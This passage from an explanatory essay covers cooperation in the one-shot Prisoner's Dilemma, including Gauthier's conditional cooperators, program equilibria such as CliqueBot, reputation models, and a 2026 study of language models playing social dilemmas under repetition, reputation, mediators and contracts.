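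In the earlier calculation, x is the chance that the opponent cooperates if one cooperates, and y is the chance that the opponent cooperates if one defects. A visible disposition can make x higher than y because the opponent sees it and responds. Unlike the argument from symmetry, this doesn't require the players to think alike.

### How often others must spot a defector

How visible do dispositions need to be? Suppose every other player is a conditional cooperator, and conditional cooperators always recognise each other but spot a defector only with probability t. They defect against the defectors they spot and cooperate with everyone else.

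A conditional cooperator in this population always earns 2. A defector earns 3 if the opponent fails to detect it and 0 otherwise, an average of 3(1 − t), so cooperating does at least as well when t is at least 1/3. A defector averages 1.5 if opponents detect it half the time, but 2.4, more than a cooperator, if they detect it only one time in five.

In any donation game, the threshold is the cost-to-benefit ratio. For general payoffs it is (T − R)/(T − P), the extra gain from cheating a cooperator divided by what a cheat loses if the victim notices in time. It is 200/600, or 1/3, for Osborne's two firms, and 1/2 for Hofstadter's prizes of $5, $3 and $1. The payoff S does not affect the threshold, because nobody in this population cheats a conditional cooperator.

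Gauthier's own formula allows for mistakes between conditional cooperators and for a mixed population. Let r be the share of conditional cooperators, and let p be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. If they fail, both defect. Gauthier set the best payoff at 1 and the worst at 0. If mutual cooperation is worth m on this scale and mutual defection n, being a conditional cooperator pays when

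```
p / (1 − t)  >  (1 − n)/(m − n)  +  (1 − r)n / (r(m − n))
```

With the payoffs used here, a conditional cooperator earns 2 in a share rp of meetings and loses 1 in a share (1 − r)(1 − t). A defector earns 3 in a share r(1 − t). The condition for a conditional cooperator to earn more than a defector reduces to p/(1 − t) > 1 + 1/(2r). The left-hand side is the ratio of how often conditional cooperators succeed with each other to how often they are exploited by a defector.

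If everyone else is a conditional cooperator and recognition between them is perfect, r and p are both 1, and t must again exceed 1/3. It must exceed 1/2 if only half the population are conditional cooperators, and 5/6 if only a tenth are. Conditional cooperators do worse when they are rare because they have fewer people to cooperate with and meet more defectors who might fool them.

This also means that being good at spotting defectors may not be enough to start cooperation. With t at 0.8 and perfect recognition between conditional cooperators, conditional cooperation does better than defecting only if conditional cooperators make up more than an eighth of the population. Below that share, a newcomer would do better to defect, even though everyone would be better off if all were conditional cooperators.

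If conditional cooperators can't tell the two types apart at all, they cooperate equally often with both, so p equals 1 − t and the left-hand side is 1. The right-hand side is never below 1.5, so among opaque people the defectors always do better.

However, conditional cooperators don't need to recognise each other very often if they rarely mistake defectors for their own kind. Suppose everyone else is a conditional cooperator, and they cooperate with each other in only 30% of meetings and with a defector in 10%. A conditional cooperator then averages 0.6 and a defector 0.3, even though x − y is only 0.2, less than the 1/3 that the earlier calculation required. The player in that calculation bore the cost of cooperating every time, whereas conditional cooperators bear it only when they take the other player for another conditional cooperator.

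### Binmore's objection

The economist and game theorist Ken Binmore called Gauthier's reasoning the transparent disposition fallacy. In *Playing Fair* (1994) and later books, he argued that it relies on the doubtful assumptions that people can commit themselves in advance to playing in a certain way and that others can see whether they have done so. He remarked that nobody could play poker if both were true. Binmore accepted that choosing a conditional disposition can be an equilibrium under these assumptions. But players who choose between visible commitments are playing a different game from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which they choose between C and D and defection still dominates.

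A defender of Gauthier can accept that these are different games and reply that the one with visible dispositions is closer to real life. People learn something about each other before they interact, and Gauthier's formula requires only partial visibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, because they often have to deliberate in public before they act.

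How well people can recognise each other's dispositions is an empirical question, and the experiments by Orbell and Dawes are not encouraging for Gauthier, since participants seemed to expect others to behave as they would themselves. Defectors also have a reason to hide their disposition. In the all-cooperator population, a defector whom others spot half the time earns less than a cooperator, but one whom they spot only 30% of the time earns more, averaging 2.1.

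Biologists call a version of this problem the green-beard effect. Suppose a single gene gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help others who have one. Such a gene could spread, but Howard notes that it is vulnerable to mutants who grow the beard but don't help anyone. A signal of cooperativeness is reliable only if it is hard to have without the disposition to cooperate.

I think the assumption about commitment is harder to defend. Suppose two conditional cooperators have correctly recognised each other and are about to move. Each already has the other's trust, so defecting would now earn 3 instead of 2. Gauthier answered that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Critics replied that a disposition may be worth having even though some of the acts it leads to are not worth doing. Someone known to take revenge even when it ruins them may be attacked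 less often, but if an attack comes anyway, taking revenge will still ruin them. In *Twenty-Five On* (2013), Gauthier stopped describing cooperators as maximizers under a constraint and argued that rational people can aim directly at outcomes that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. This avoids the claim that a maximizer would cooperate at the last moment, but it gives up the standard view of rational choice that Binmore was defending.

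Binmore also insisted that a rational player must be able to handle opponents who reason differently. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes him as writing that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents." Gauthier's constrained maximizers don't meet this standard, because they cooperate even with someone who would cooperate unconditionally, and so get 2 when they could get 3 by defecting. The philosopher Peter Danielson proposed a less generous disposition, which he called reciprocal cooperation. A player with this disposition cooperates only if the other player would cooperate in response to cooperation and defect in response to defection. This is essentially player 1's response in Howard's equilibrium, and it earns 3 against an unconditional cooperator.

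Danielson also changed the question from how a person should play to how a designer should build a player. A person can drop an intention when the time comes to act on it, but a program with no instruction to reconsider will carry out its policy even when defecting would give a higher payoff. The designer still has to make sure the program reaches a decision, since two programs that each wait for the other's decision may never move. Programs can also be made visible to each other more easily than people can. Binmore himself had suggested studying players who exchange Gödel numbers before a game, each encoding the full text of a player's program.

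## Reading the opponent's source code: 1984 to 2010

LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues report in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* that Binmore considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational even when players exchanged Gödel numbers. But a very short program is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium, and researchers came up with that program at least three times.

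The economist Preston McAfee described it in an unpublished 1984 paper as a formula in the mathematical theory of computation. J. V. Howard published a version in the programming language BASIC in 1988 and heard of McAfee's work only as the article was going to press. Rubinstein (1998), in *Computability Restraints*, credited both and restated the idea for Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of a computer. Tennenholtz came to it in 2004 through software agents that act for people on the internet, such as programs that bid for eBay users.

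LaVictoire and colleagues gave the program its current name, CliqueBot. Tennenholtz's version has three lines:

```
IF P1 = P2 THEN DO (1,0);
ELSE DO (0,1);
STOP;
```

P1 and P2 are the texts of the two players' programs, and the numbers in brackets are the probabilities of cooperating and defecting.

### Two routes to the same program

Howard wanted to restate Rapoport's argument from symmetry without assuming that anyone is rational. His article describes an imaginary tournament in which players wear masks, so nobody can recognise an individual, but each program receives its opponent's code and can recognise its type. CliqueBot only compares its opponent's code with its own, without predicting what the opponent will do. If both programs tried to predict each other, neither might ever finish, and the prediction seems useless anyway because defecting is better whatever the opponent does.

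Suppose five CliqueBots and five DefectBots enter, and each plays the other nine once. With the payoffs used here, every DefectBot earns 0, because the CliqueBots defect against it. Every CliqueBot earns 2 from each of its four copies, or 8 in total.

Rubinstein started from reasons a player might give for cooperating. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent does" does not determine a move when both players follow it. "I cooperate because otherwise my opponent will defect" requires a player to know how the opponent's intentions depend on the player's own move. "I cooperate if and only if my opponent is like me" has neither problem, and a machine can carry it out.

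### How a program can contain its own text

To compare the opponent's text with its own, a program needs a copy of its own text. Tennenholtz's language provides one. In an ordinary language, the programmer might try pasting the program's text into the program, but each paste makes the program longer, so the pasted copy is always incomplete.

The solution is to store part of the text and use it twice. Howard first does this in English. His text is a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions are to check whether the other text consists of the quoted passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks. Howard's text has this form itself, so a copy of it passes the check. His BASIC program works the same way. It has 18 lines of instructions, the same 18 lines stored as data, and a final line that marks the end.

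Programmers call a program that reproduces its own text a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. In the modern language Python, a CliqueBot that supplies its own text fits in four lines:

```
t = 't = %r\nme = t %% t\ndef play(opponent):\n    return "C" if opponent == me else "D"\n'
me = t % t
def play(opponent):
    return "C" if opponent == me else "D"
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program, with a gap, written %r, where the template belongs. The second line fills the gap with the template, which produces the program's complete text. The last two lines compare the opponent's text with it. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 implies that programmers can write such a program in any general-purpose language.

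### Two CliqueBots in equilibrium

Here are the payoffs when each player submits one of three programs, with the row player's first:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 |
| DefectBot | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| CliqueBot | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If one player submits any other program instead, its text differs from CliqueBot's, so the opponent's CliqueBot defects. The new program either defects, which earns its player 0, or cooperates, which earns −1. Both are less than 2, so neither player can gain by changing programs, and the pair is a program equilibrium.

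The proof covers every replacement program because it uses only the difference between the replacement's text and CliqueBot's. Even a replacement that treats every opponent exactly as CliqueBot does earns less than 2.

CliqueBot also cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only with a copy of itself, which cooperates too. The green beard in the last section was an unreliable signal because a mutant could grow one without helping anybody. Howard points out that here the whole program serves as the beard, so no player can have the signal without the behaviour.

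Reading source code also makes it easier for cooperation to get started. Gauthier's conditional cooperators had to make up more than an eighth of the population if others spotted defectors 80% of the time. In a large population where a share r are CliqueBots and the rest are DefectBots, a CliqueBot averages 2r and a DefectBot averages 0, so CliqueBots do better however rare they are.

### Where the dominance argument fails

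One premise of the dominance argument is that defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the opponent's move. This is still true when two CliqueBots meet. Both cooperate, but if one could somehow output D while the other still output C, its player would get 3 instead of 2.

But players in the program game cannot choose that outcome. To defect, a player has to submit a program that outputs D against CliqueBot. Such a program isn't CliqueBot, so the opponent's CliqueBot outputs D as well. The argument assumes that the opponent's move stays the same when the player's choice changes. That holds for programs without input, but it fails when the opponent's program reads the player's.

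CliqueBot cooperates with probability 1 if the other player submits CliqueBot and 0 if the other player submits DefectBot. This difference is far above the 1/3 needed to make cooperating worthwhile in the earlier calculation. Unlike in the argument from symmetry, the difference is causal, because the opponent's program receives the player's text and responds to it. Evidential and causal decision theorists can therefore agree that CliqueBot is the better choice against CliqueBot.

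CooperateBot cooperates with CliqueBot, just as another copy of CliqueBot would, but it earns −1 because CliqueBot responds to its opponent's text. This is why Rubinstein describes choosing a machine as choosing a response to the opponent's entire description rather than to the opponent's action.

Reading the opponent's code makes it safe to cooperate, which partly explains the result, but a player's reason not to defect comes from being read. Suppose that only player 1's program receives the opponent's code, while player 2's program gets no input and makes a fixed move. Player 1 could submit a program that cooperates only with CooperateBot. If player 2 knew this, they would have reason to submit CooperateBot, which would earn them 2, rather than DefectBot, which would earn 0. But player 1 could then switch to DefectBot and get 3, because player 2's program cannot respond to the change. In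 equilibrium, player 1's program must therefore defect, and player 2's best response is to submit a program that defects too.

If only one player's program can read the other's source code, that player has no incentive to cooperate. The other player would have an incentive if they could trust the first. Mutual cooperation requires both programs to read each other's source code.

### The folk theorem

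Tennenholtz showed that programs can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation, both in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in every other finite game. With two players, a program equilibrium can produce any pair of payoffs that the players could get by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, as long as each gets at least the payoff it can guarantee itself. If each player submits a single program rather than choosing among programs at random, no equilibrium produces any other pair.

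In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee 0 by defecting. So the players could, for example, agree that player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time, which gives player 1 an average of 0.5 and player 2 an average of 2.5. Both submit the same text:

```
program Agreed(opponents_source, my_role):
    if opponents_source != my_source:
        return D
    if my_role == 1:
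        return C
    else:
        return C or D with equal probability
```

Player 1 gets a bad deal but cannot improve on it alone, because any other text would make player 2's program defect and leave player 1 with at most 0. In the most extreme case, player 2 cooperates only a third of the time, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0 and player 2 about 2.67.

The general proof has the same structure. The program contains a part for each role in the agreed outcome and a punishment for each player. The punishment is the choice by the others that makes that player's best possible payoff as low as possible. If all the texts match, each program plays its part. If one player's text differs, the other programs punish that player, who cannot gain from the change as long as the agreed payoff is at least as high as the best payoff available under punishment. Conversely, in a two-player game, neither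 player would accept less than the payoff it can guarantee itself, because it could submit a program that ignores its input and secures that payoff.

Game theorists call this a folk theorem after a similar result about repeated games, which was widely known in the field before anyone published it. In a repeated game, a cheat earns 3 in the first round and is punished in later rounds, so the threat of punishment works only if the players care enough about the future. In the program game, the punishment comes in the same move as the offence, so the threat works even if the game lasts only one round.

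### Commitments that respond to commitments

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues noticed in *A commitment folk theorem* (2010) that people use similar arrangements without computers. A shop may advertise a price and promise to match any competitor's lower advertised price. Suppose both of Osborne's firms advertise the high price with this promise. If one firm advertises the low price instead, the other's price falls too, so the firm that switched earns 600 instead of 1200. It would earn 1000 by keeping its price high.

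Some promises of this kind contradict each other. If two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring each commitment to name a definite move for every commitment the other player might make. A shop's price may depend on what the competitor's advertisement says, but not on the price the competitor ends up charging. Nigel Howard had dealt with the same circularity by building level upon level of policies. Here one level is enough, because both commitments are fixed texts before either produces a move.

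Their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma is a divorce. Each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, and can hire a lawyer to make the choice. Lawyers know each other's types. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. A spouse can also act without a lawyer, and the other side's lawyer then cannot find out in advance what that spouse will do. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other option, whatever the other spouse does, and if both spouses hire one, each gets a payoff of 2.

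The flexible lawyer has this advantage because the list of options is short. If some lawyers cooperated only with tough lawyers, it would be better to hire a tough one against them. The same can happen in the program game, where someone could submit a program that cooperates only with DefectBot. DefectBot earns 3 against that program and CliqueBot earns 0, so no program is best against every opponent.

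Kalai and colleagues also proved a more complete folk theorem than Tennenholtz's. In one of their games, two players can each fight or give way. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. Tossing a coin to decide who gives way would give them an average of 5 each. If they randomize independently, the best equal payoff is only 3.125 each, so Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover the coin-toss outcome.

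To let players randomise jointly, Kalai and colleagues allow each player's commitment to contain a number between 0 and 1. If both commitments name the same agreement, the two numbers are added, and the fractional part of the sum determines who gives way. If either player picks a number at random, the result is random too, so the other cannot bias the draw. If the commitments name different agreements, each player falls back on a punishment. This extension adds no new average payoffs in the donation game, because a player who cooperates with probability p against an opponent who cooperates with probability q averages 3q − p, whether or not they cooperate at the same time.

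These results show that source access makes cooperation possible, but none of them rules out mutual defection. Two spouses who both hire tough lawyers are in equilibrium, and so are two players who both submit DefectBot. The equilibrium with two DefectBots is not very stable, though. A player who expects DefectBot can submit CliqueBot instead and still get 0, and the other player would then gain 2 by submitting the same CliqueBot. They stay at 0 because neither knows whether the other will switch to CliqueBot, or which CliqueBot text to use.

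### One extra space

Howard noticed that there are many different CliqueBots. Adding an extra space to one line of the program, and making the same change in the stored data, creates a new program that cooperates with its own copies. The new program and the original defect against each other despite this trivial difference. LaVictoire and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call the equilibria in Tennenholtz's folk theorem "very brittle".

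A careless edit can be worse than a failure to match. Suppose someone adds a space to the third line of the Python program but forgets to change the template. The edited program still rebuilds the original text and compares opponents with it, so it cooperates with the original CliqueBot. The original defects because of the extra space, and the programmer who made the edit gets −1.

If the programmers make no such mistake, they lose only the benefits of cooperation when their programs don't match. Suppose there are ten equally natural ways to write CliqueBot and each player picks one at random. The texts match one time in ten, so each player averages 0.2, compared with 0 for a pair of DefectBots. But most real programs can be written in far more than ten ways, and two strangers would almost never write the same one.

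The simplest remedy is for the players to talk first. Kalai and colleagues imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of standard contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They would probably fail if they couldn't speak, but a conversation is enough, even if it isn't binding. Once each expects the other to sign a particular contract, it is in each one's interest to sign it too. Agreeing on a text for CliqueBot works the same way, but a promise to cooperate in the base game does not, because each player would gain 1 by breaking it.

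Players who cannot talk need a program that accepts more opponents. It might accept any text on a list, but LaVictoire and colleagues object that the programmers would still have to anticipate each other. Howard suggests comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs could then differ in everything else, and could even keep records of past games, which would otherwise change their text and stop them from matching. To be safe, a program must also check that no other part of its opponent's code overrides the subroutine's move. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners’ Dilemma*, generalised Howard's program to recognise similar programs as well as exact copies.

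How similar two programs must be to count as similar enough is hard to define in general. Ignoring spaces and comments is easy, but a programmer can write the same procedure in many ways that do not look alike. *Loebian cooperation version 2*, an online draft on self-referential programs, runs into this difficulty in defining a "minor change" to a program. A program cannot simply accept every program that behaves as it does, because no program can decide in all cases whether two others behave the same way. Later researchers gave up comparing texts and wrote programs that search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, or run the opponent's code to find out. Oesterheld notes that CliqueBot defects against all of these more tolerant programs, and they defect against it.

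### Is it still the Prisoner's Dilemma?

Howard argues that two players with the same program are still separate individuals, as twins are, in reply to the objection that they are really one player with no conflict to resolve. Two players who submit CliqueBot each care only about their own payoff. If they shared a single interest, each would care about the combined payoff, and cooperating would be the obvious choice. Howard adds that the programs need not be alike. A programmer can write two different programs, P and Q, that each cooperate with the other but not with a copy of themselves.

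A more serious objection, which Binmore made against Gauthier, is that the players are no longer playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the original game, nobody shows anyone a program, and nobody guarantees what the opponent will do. The objection is correct about the rules. The results concern a larger game in which players choose how their moves will depend on each other's source code, and Howard presents the tournament as a model of the problem, not as the problem itself.

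The larger game depends on a guarantee that each program receives the code its opponent runs. Without it, a player could show CliqueBot and run DefectBot, earning 3 while the opponent gets −1. Both players would do this and end up back at mutual defection. The guarantee also has to cover the machine that runs the code, because two machines may interpret the same text differently. Tennenholtz remarks that the computer running the programs need not be the authority that carries out their moves. Somebody must still ensure that the players make the moves their programs select.

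An imperfect guarantee can be enough. Suppose that when a player tries to swap programs, the opponent's CliqueBot receives the real code with probability g and the false code otherwise. The calculation is then the same as for a defector among Gauthier's conditional cooperators, so honesty does at least as well as trying to swap if g is 1/3 or more.

Taylor's complaint about metagames applies here too. If an outside party can guarantee the code, it could presumably enforce a contract to cooperate, and then the players would not need to read programs. But a guarantor of code has less to do than an enforcer of contracts. It does not have to know the payoffs, judge whether anyone has cheated or impose a penalty, because the programs contain the punishment. Kalai and colleagues also let any player decline to commit and still play. However, CliqueBot works only if both players have chosen the same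 text, which is similar to signing the same contract.

The practical importance of the results therefore depends on whether there are players whose decision rules others can read and trust. Cooper and colleagues suggest AI agents and institutions that are transparent to each other as examples. Most people and firms can show each other only their past behaviour.

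## Knowing how the opponent treats others: from 1998

Past behaviour is often easy to look up, but knowing it does not by itself make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose two players meet once, each knows the other's record, and nobody else will ever learn what they do. Each gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other's record shows, so even a record of constant cooperation is no reason to cooperate.

A record can sustain cooperation only if it includes today's move and later partners see it. A player who defects still gains 1 today, but loses 3 each time a later partner refuses to cooperate because of it. Biologists call cooperation sustained this way indirect reciprocity, because the reward for helping comes from a third party.

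### Image scoring

The best-known model is in Nowak and Sigmund's *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (1998). Players play a one-sided donation game, so in each encounter only the donor decides whether to help. Each player has an image score, which starts at 0, rises by 1 when the player helps and falls by 1 when the player refuses. A player's strategy is the minimum score a recipient needs to get help.

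In one simulation, 100 players had on average 2.5 encounters each per generation, and those who earned more left more offspring. A player who helped lost a tenth of what the recipient gained. After 166 generations, every player followed the rule of helping anyone with a score of 0 or more.

Real people do not know everyone's score. Nowak and Sigmund simplified the model to work out how much people need to know. A player's image is either good or bad and depends only on that player's last move as a donor. Discriminators help everyone except players they know have a bad image. The chance that a donor knows the recipient's image is k.

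Suppose everyone is a discriminator and one donor considers refusing to help. With the payoffs used here, refusing saves the donor 1 but leaves them with a bad image until their next turn as donor. Players are donors and recipients equally often, so in a long game they have on average one turn as recipient before then. The donor they meet in that turn knows about the refusal with probability k and, if so, withholds a benefit of 3. The first donor therefore loses 3k on average by refusing, so helping is better if k is above 1/3. In general, for helping to be better, the chance of knowing a partner's image must exceed the cost-to-benefit ratio, c/b.

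A short game may end before the bad image does any harm, so the average number of rounds must exceed (bk + c)/(bk − c). With the payoffs used here, the threshold is 2 rounds if donors always know the recipient's image (k = 1), 5 if they know it half the time, and 11 if they know it 40% of the time.

Gauthier's conditional cooperators had to spot defectors with the same probability, 1/3. In both cases a defector gains 1 and risks losing 3, although here the loss comes later and from a different player. Nowak and Sigmund also point out that their condition resembles Hamilton's rule, which says that helping relatives can evolve if relatedness exceeds c/b.

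Discriminators must also be common enough. In long games, they need to make up more than c/(bk) of the population to keep defectors out, which is a third if everyone's image is known and two thirds if k is one half. Keeping defectors out is harder in large groups if only a few people witness each encounter. When about ten random onlookers saw each encounter, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

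### The cost of refusing a defector

Image scoring treats all refusals alike, so a discriminator who refuses to help a known defector gets a bad image and may lose help because of it.

This is a serious problem for self-interested players. In the calculation above, helping lowers a player's payoff by 1 and protects future help worth 3k. Neither amount depends on the recipient, so a player does best to help everyone, including known defectors, if k is above 1/3, and nobody if k is below 1/3. A player loses nothing by discriminating only when k is exactly 1/3, and then every other policy is just as good.

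In the simulations, unconditional helpers do as well as discriminators when there are no defectors, so their numbers can drift upwards by chance. Once there are enough unconditional helpers, defectors can invade and exploit them until discriminators spread again. In one version of the model, defectors can take over only if they appear rarely. Frequent small invasions mainly hurt the unconditional helpers and leave the population with more discriminators, whereas a long period without defectors gives unconditional helpers time to accumulate.

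### Recording why a player defected

The economist Robert Sugden had described a remedy in 1986. In his model, everyone starts in good standing and loses it by refusing to help someone else in good standing. Players keep their standing when they refuse someone in bad standing. A player who refuses a known defector therefore saves 1 and loses nothing later, while a player who refuses a cooperator still risks losing 3. This makes discriminating better than helping everyone or helping no one.

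In 2004 the theoretical biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for all the rules of this kind that work. They assumed that a player's new reputation, good or bad, could depend on the player's move, the player's current reputation and the recipient's reputation. This allows 256 ways of assigning reputations, and they combined each with 16 ways of deciding whom to help. Eight combinations, now known as the leading eight, kept cooperation high even though players sometimes made mistakes, and resisted invasion by players who behaved differently. All eight assign the following reputations:

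| What the player did | Image scoring | Leading eight |
|---|---|---|
| Helped someone with a good reputation | Good | Good |
| Refused someone with a good reputation | Bad | Bad |
| Refused someone with a bad reputation, while having a good one | Bad | Good |

The eight rules differ only in how they judge a good player who helps a bad one, a bad player who helps another bad one, and a bad player who refuses to help another bad one. Each of these actions can count as good or bad, which gives eight combinations. Under all eight rules, a player with a bad reputation can regain a good one by helping someone with a good reputation.

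These rules need more information than image scoring. To judge a refusal, an observer must know the recipient's reputation at the time, which depends on how the recipient had treated others and on those others' reputations. Nowak and Sigmund thought standing was a good approximation to how human communities work, but warned that errors can spread. An observer who mistakes a justified refusal for an unjustified one will refuse to help the refuser, and other people may then think badly of the observer.

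Programs that can read each other can make a similar check without any history. PrudentBot tests how its opponent treats DefectBot, and some strategies written in ordinary language evaluate how others treat third parties.

### What past moves alone can support

*Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* (Takahashi, 2010) showed that a large community can sustain cooperation even if players see only their partner's past moves and not the reasons for them. In its solution, players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, whatever their partner's record.

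A simple rule does this with the payoffs used here. Players cooperate with anyone whose last move was C, and defect one time in three against anyone whose last move was D. If future games matter as much as the present one, defecting gains 1 now and loses an average of 1 (a third of 3) in the next game. Nobody can gain by breaking the rule, so if everyone starts by cooperating, they all continue to earn 2. If players care less about the future, they must punish more often.

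But *Community enforcement with observation costs* (Awaya, 2014) notes that Takahashi's result fails if looking up a partner's record costs even a tiny amount, because indifferent players would do just as well without looking. Awaya restores cooperation by letting the players talk.

In *Observations on Cooperation*, the economists Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin identify another weakness. In a large population, a few people will probably not respond to incentives and will, for example, always defect or choose at random. They therefore add a small share of such committed players to their model, in which randomly paired players see a few of each other's past moves, and examine which equilibria survive as that share shrinks towards zero.

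Committed players make records informative, because a player who has often defected is then more likely to defect again. The effect on cooperation depends on whether defecting gains more against a cooperator or against a defector. The paper calls the first kind of game an offensive Prisoner's Dilemma and the second a defensive one.

In offensive games, the only stable outcome is that everyone defects, however many moves players see. Players who sometimes defect prefer to do so against partners who are likely to cooperate, which means partners with good records. Players with bad records therefore get at least as much cooperation as players with good ones, so always defecting earns the most.

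In defensive games, cooperation can be stable if players see at least two moves. They cooperate if they see no defections, defect if they see two or more, and are split between the two if they see exactly one. If nobody punished a single defection, a player could defect occasionally with little risk, because opponents would almost never see two defections, but if everybody punished it, each defection would lead to more than one further defection and cooperation would collapse.

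Osborne's two firms are in a defensive game. Suppose many such firms meet at random, each sees two of its rival's past prices, and the few committed firms set prices by tossing a coin. Heller and Mohlin's equation then implies that about 13% of the other firms respond to a single low price by charging a low price themselves.

The paper also considers players who see both sides of their partner's past games. Cooperation can then be stable if a lone defector gains less than half of what the victim loses. The results for three of the games in earlier sections are as follows:

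| Game | Gain from defecting against a cooperator | Gain from defecting against a defector | Cooperation if players see only the partner's moves | Cooperation if they see both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osborne's firms | 200 | 800 | Stable | Stable |
| Payoffs used here | 1 | 1 | Possible but fragile | Stable |
| Hofstadter's prizes | $2 | $1 | Not stable | Not stable |

The donation game lies exactly on the border between offensive and defensive games. Many strategies, including Takahashi's, can support cooperation there. But a small group of players can depart from any of these strategies without doing worse than the rest, and only defection is stable against such groups.

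These results assume that players respond only to their partner's record and not to the date or their own past. Without that assumption, Heller and Mohlin could prove only that full cooperation is impossible in offensive games, so partial cooperation might still be possible.

Giving players less information can help them cooperate. Cooperation can be stable in every Prisoner's Dilemma if the record shows only what a partner did to people who cooperated. Players can then punish defectors without harming their own records, because defecting against a defector isn't recorded. Standing rules also let players punish without harming their standing, but they record the defection and don't count it against the player.

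An experiment suggests that some people are committed players. In *Observability of Partners’ Past Play and Cooperation*, Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021) matched paid participants at random and found that access to partners' records may not by itself increase cooperation. They estimated that some participants always defected.

### Language models with and without records

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared reputation with other ways of supporting cooperation among AI models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and gave the moves neutral names.

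The models played four games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cooperated lost 1 and the other player gained 2, a cost-to-benefit ratio of 1/2. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each named a price from $2 to $5, and the seller with the lower price gained at the other's expense. In the Trust Game, one player decided whether to invest more money with the other, who decided whether to share the returns. In the Public Goods Game, three players chose whether to pay into a pot that grew by half and was then split equally.

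When the models played a game once, the five newer ones nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o was told to maximise its own points, but it cooperated about half the time in most of the games, which is close to the rate among people in one-shot experiments.

The researchers then added four kinds of support:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and see the last three rounds.
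- **Reputation:** partners change every round. In one version, players see their partner's last three rounds. In the other, they also see the earlier rounds of the players their partner had met, and so on.
- **Mediators:** players can let a mediator move for them. A good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does.
- **Contracts:** players can sign an agreement to pay each other depending on their moves, which takes effect only if all sign.

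The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0% is what players get if all defect and 100% is what they get if all cooperate:

| | All four games | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Played once | 7% | 10% |
| Reputation, longer records | 23% | 36% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | 41% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% |
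| Mediators | 70% | 83% |
| Contracts | 80% | 84% |

In theory, reputation should have been enough to sustain cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four kinds of support make cooperation an equilibrium, using Sugden's standing rule for the version with longer records. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 1 but loses 2 if the next partner retaliates. With an 80% chance of another round, the expected loss is 1.6, which exceeds the gain. But everyone defecting is also an equilibrium, and players benefit from cooperating only if others reward it.

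The models did punish bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They were less consistent in rewarding good ones, and cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Players lack a history only in the first round, so part of the difference may come from a general decline in cooperation as the game went on. Still, the models' written reasoning contains little sign of indirect reciprocity. They sometimes gave returning good or bad treatment as a reason in the repeated games but not in the reputation games, where they mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of decisions.

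When the models had only the partner's record, their score in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 54% to 41% to 32% as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 80% to 90%. The theory predicts the opposite, because a good record is worth more to a player who will have more partners.

The evidence that longer records do harm is weaker. The models did worse with longer records in all four games, but the difference was large only in the Trust Game, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it reversed under some other settings. Each combination of models played only three times, so small differences are unreliable.

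Mediators and contracts worked better partly because one good proposal was enough for everybody. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a good mediator, which helps explain why contracts did better than mediators. Mediation needs someone to carry out the mediator's moves, and contracts need someone to enforce the payments, while repetition needs only players who remember each other.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Without repetition, mediators or contracts, cooperation fell further, to 2%. It rose to 99% with repetition and to about 100% with mediators or contracts, as the models that handled these arrangements badly died out. They could not run the same simulation for reputation, because it requires a payoff for each fixed match-up of models, and partners keep changing in the reputation games.

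## Proving what the opponent will do: 2013 to 2026

A program with the opponent's source code can predict the opponent's move without any record of past games. CliqueBot only compares the opponent's source code with its own, so a single extra space makes it defect. At a workshop in Berkeley in April 2013, Barasz and colleagues developed programs that instead search for a mathematical proof of what the opponent will do.

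### FairBot

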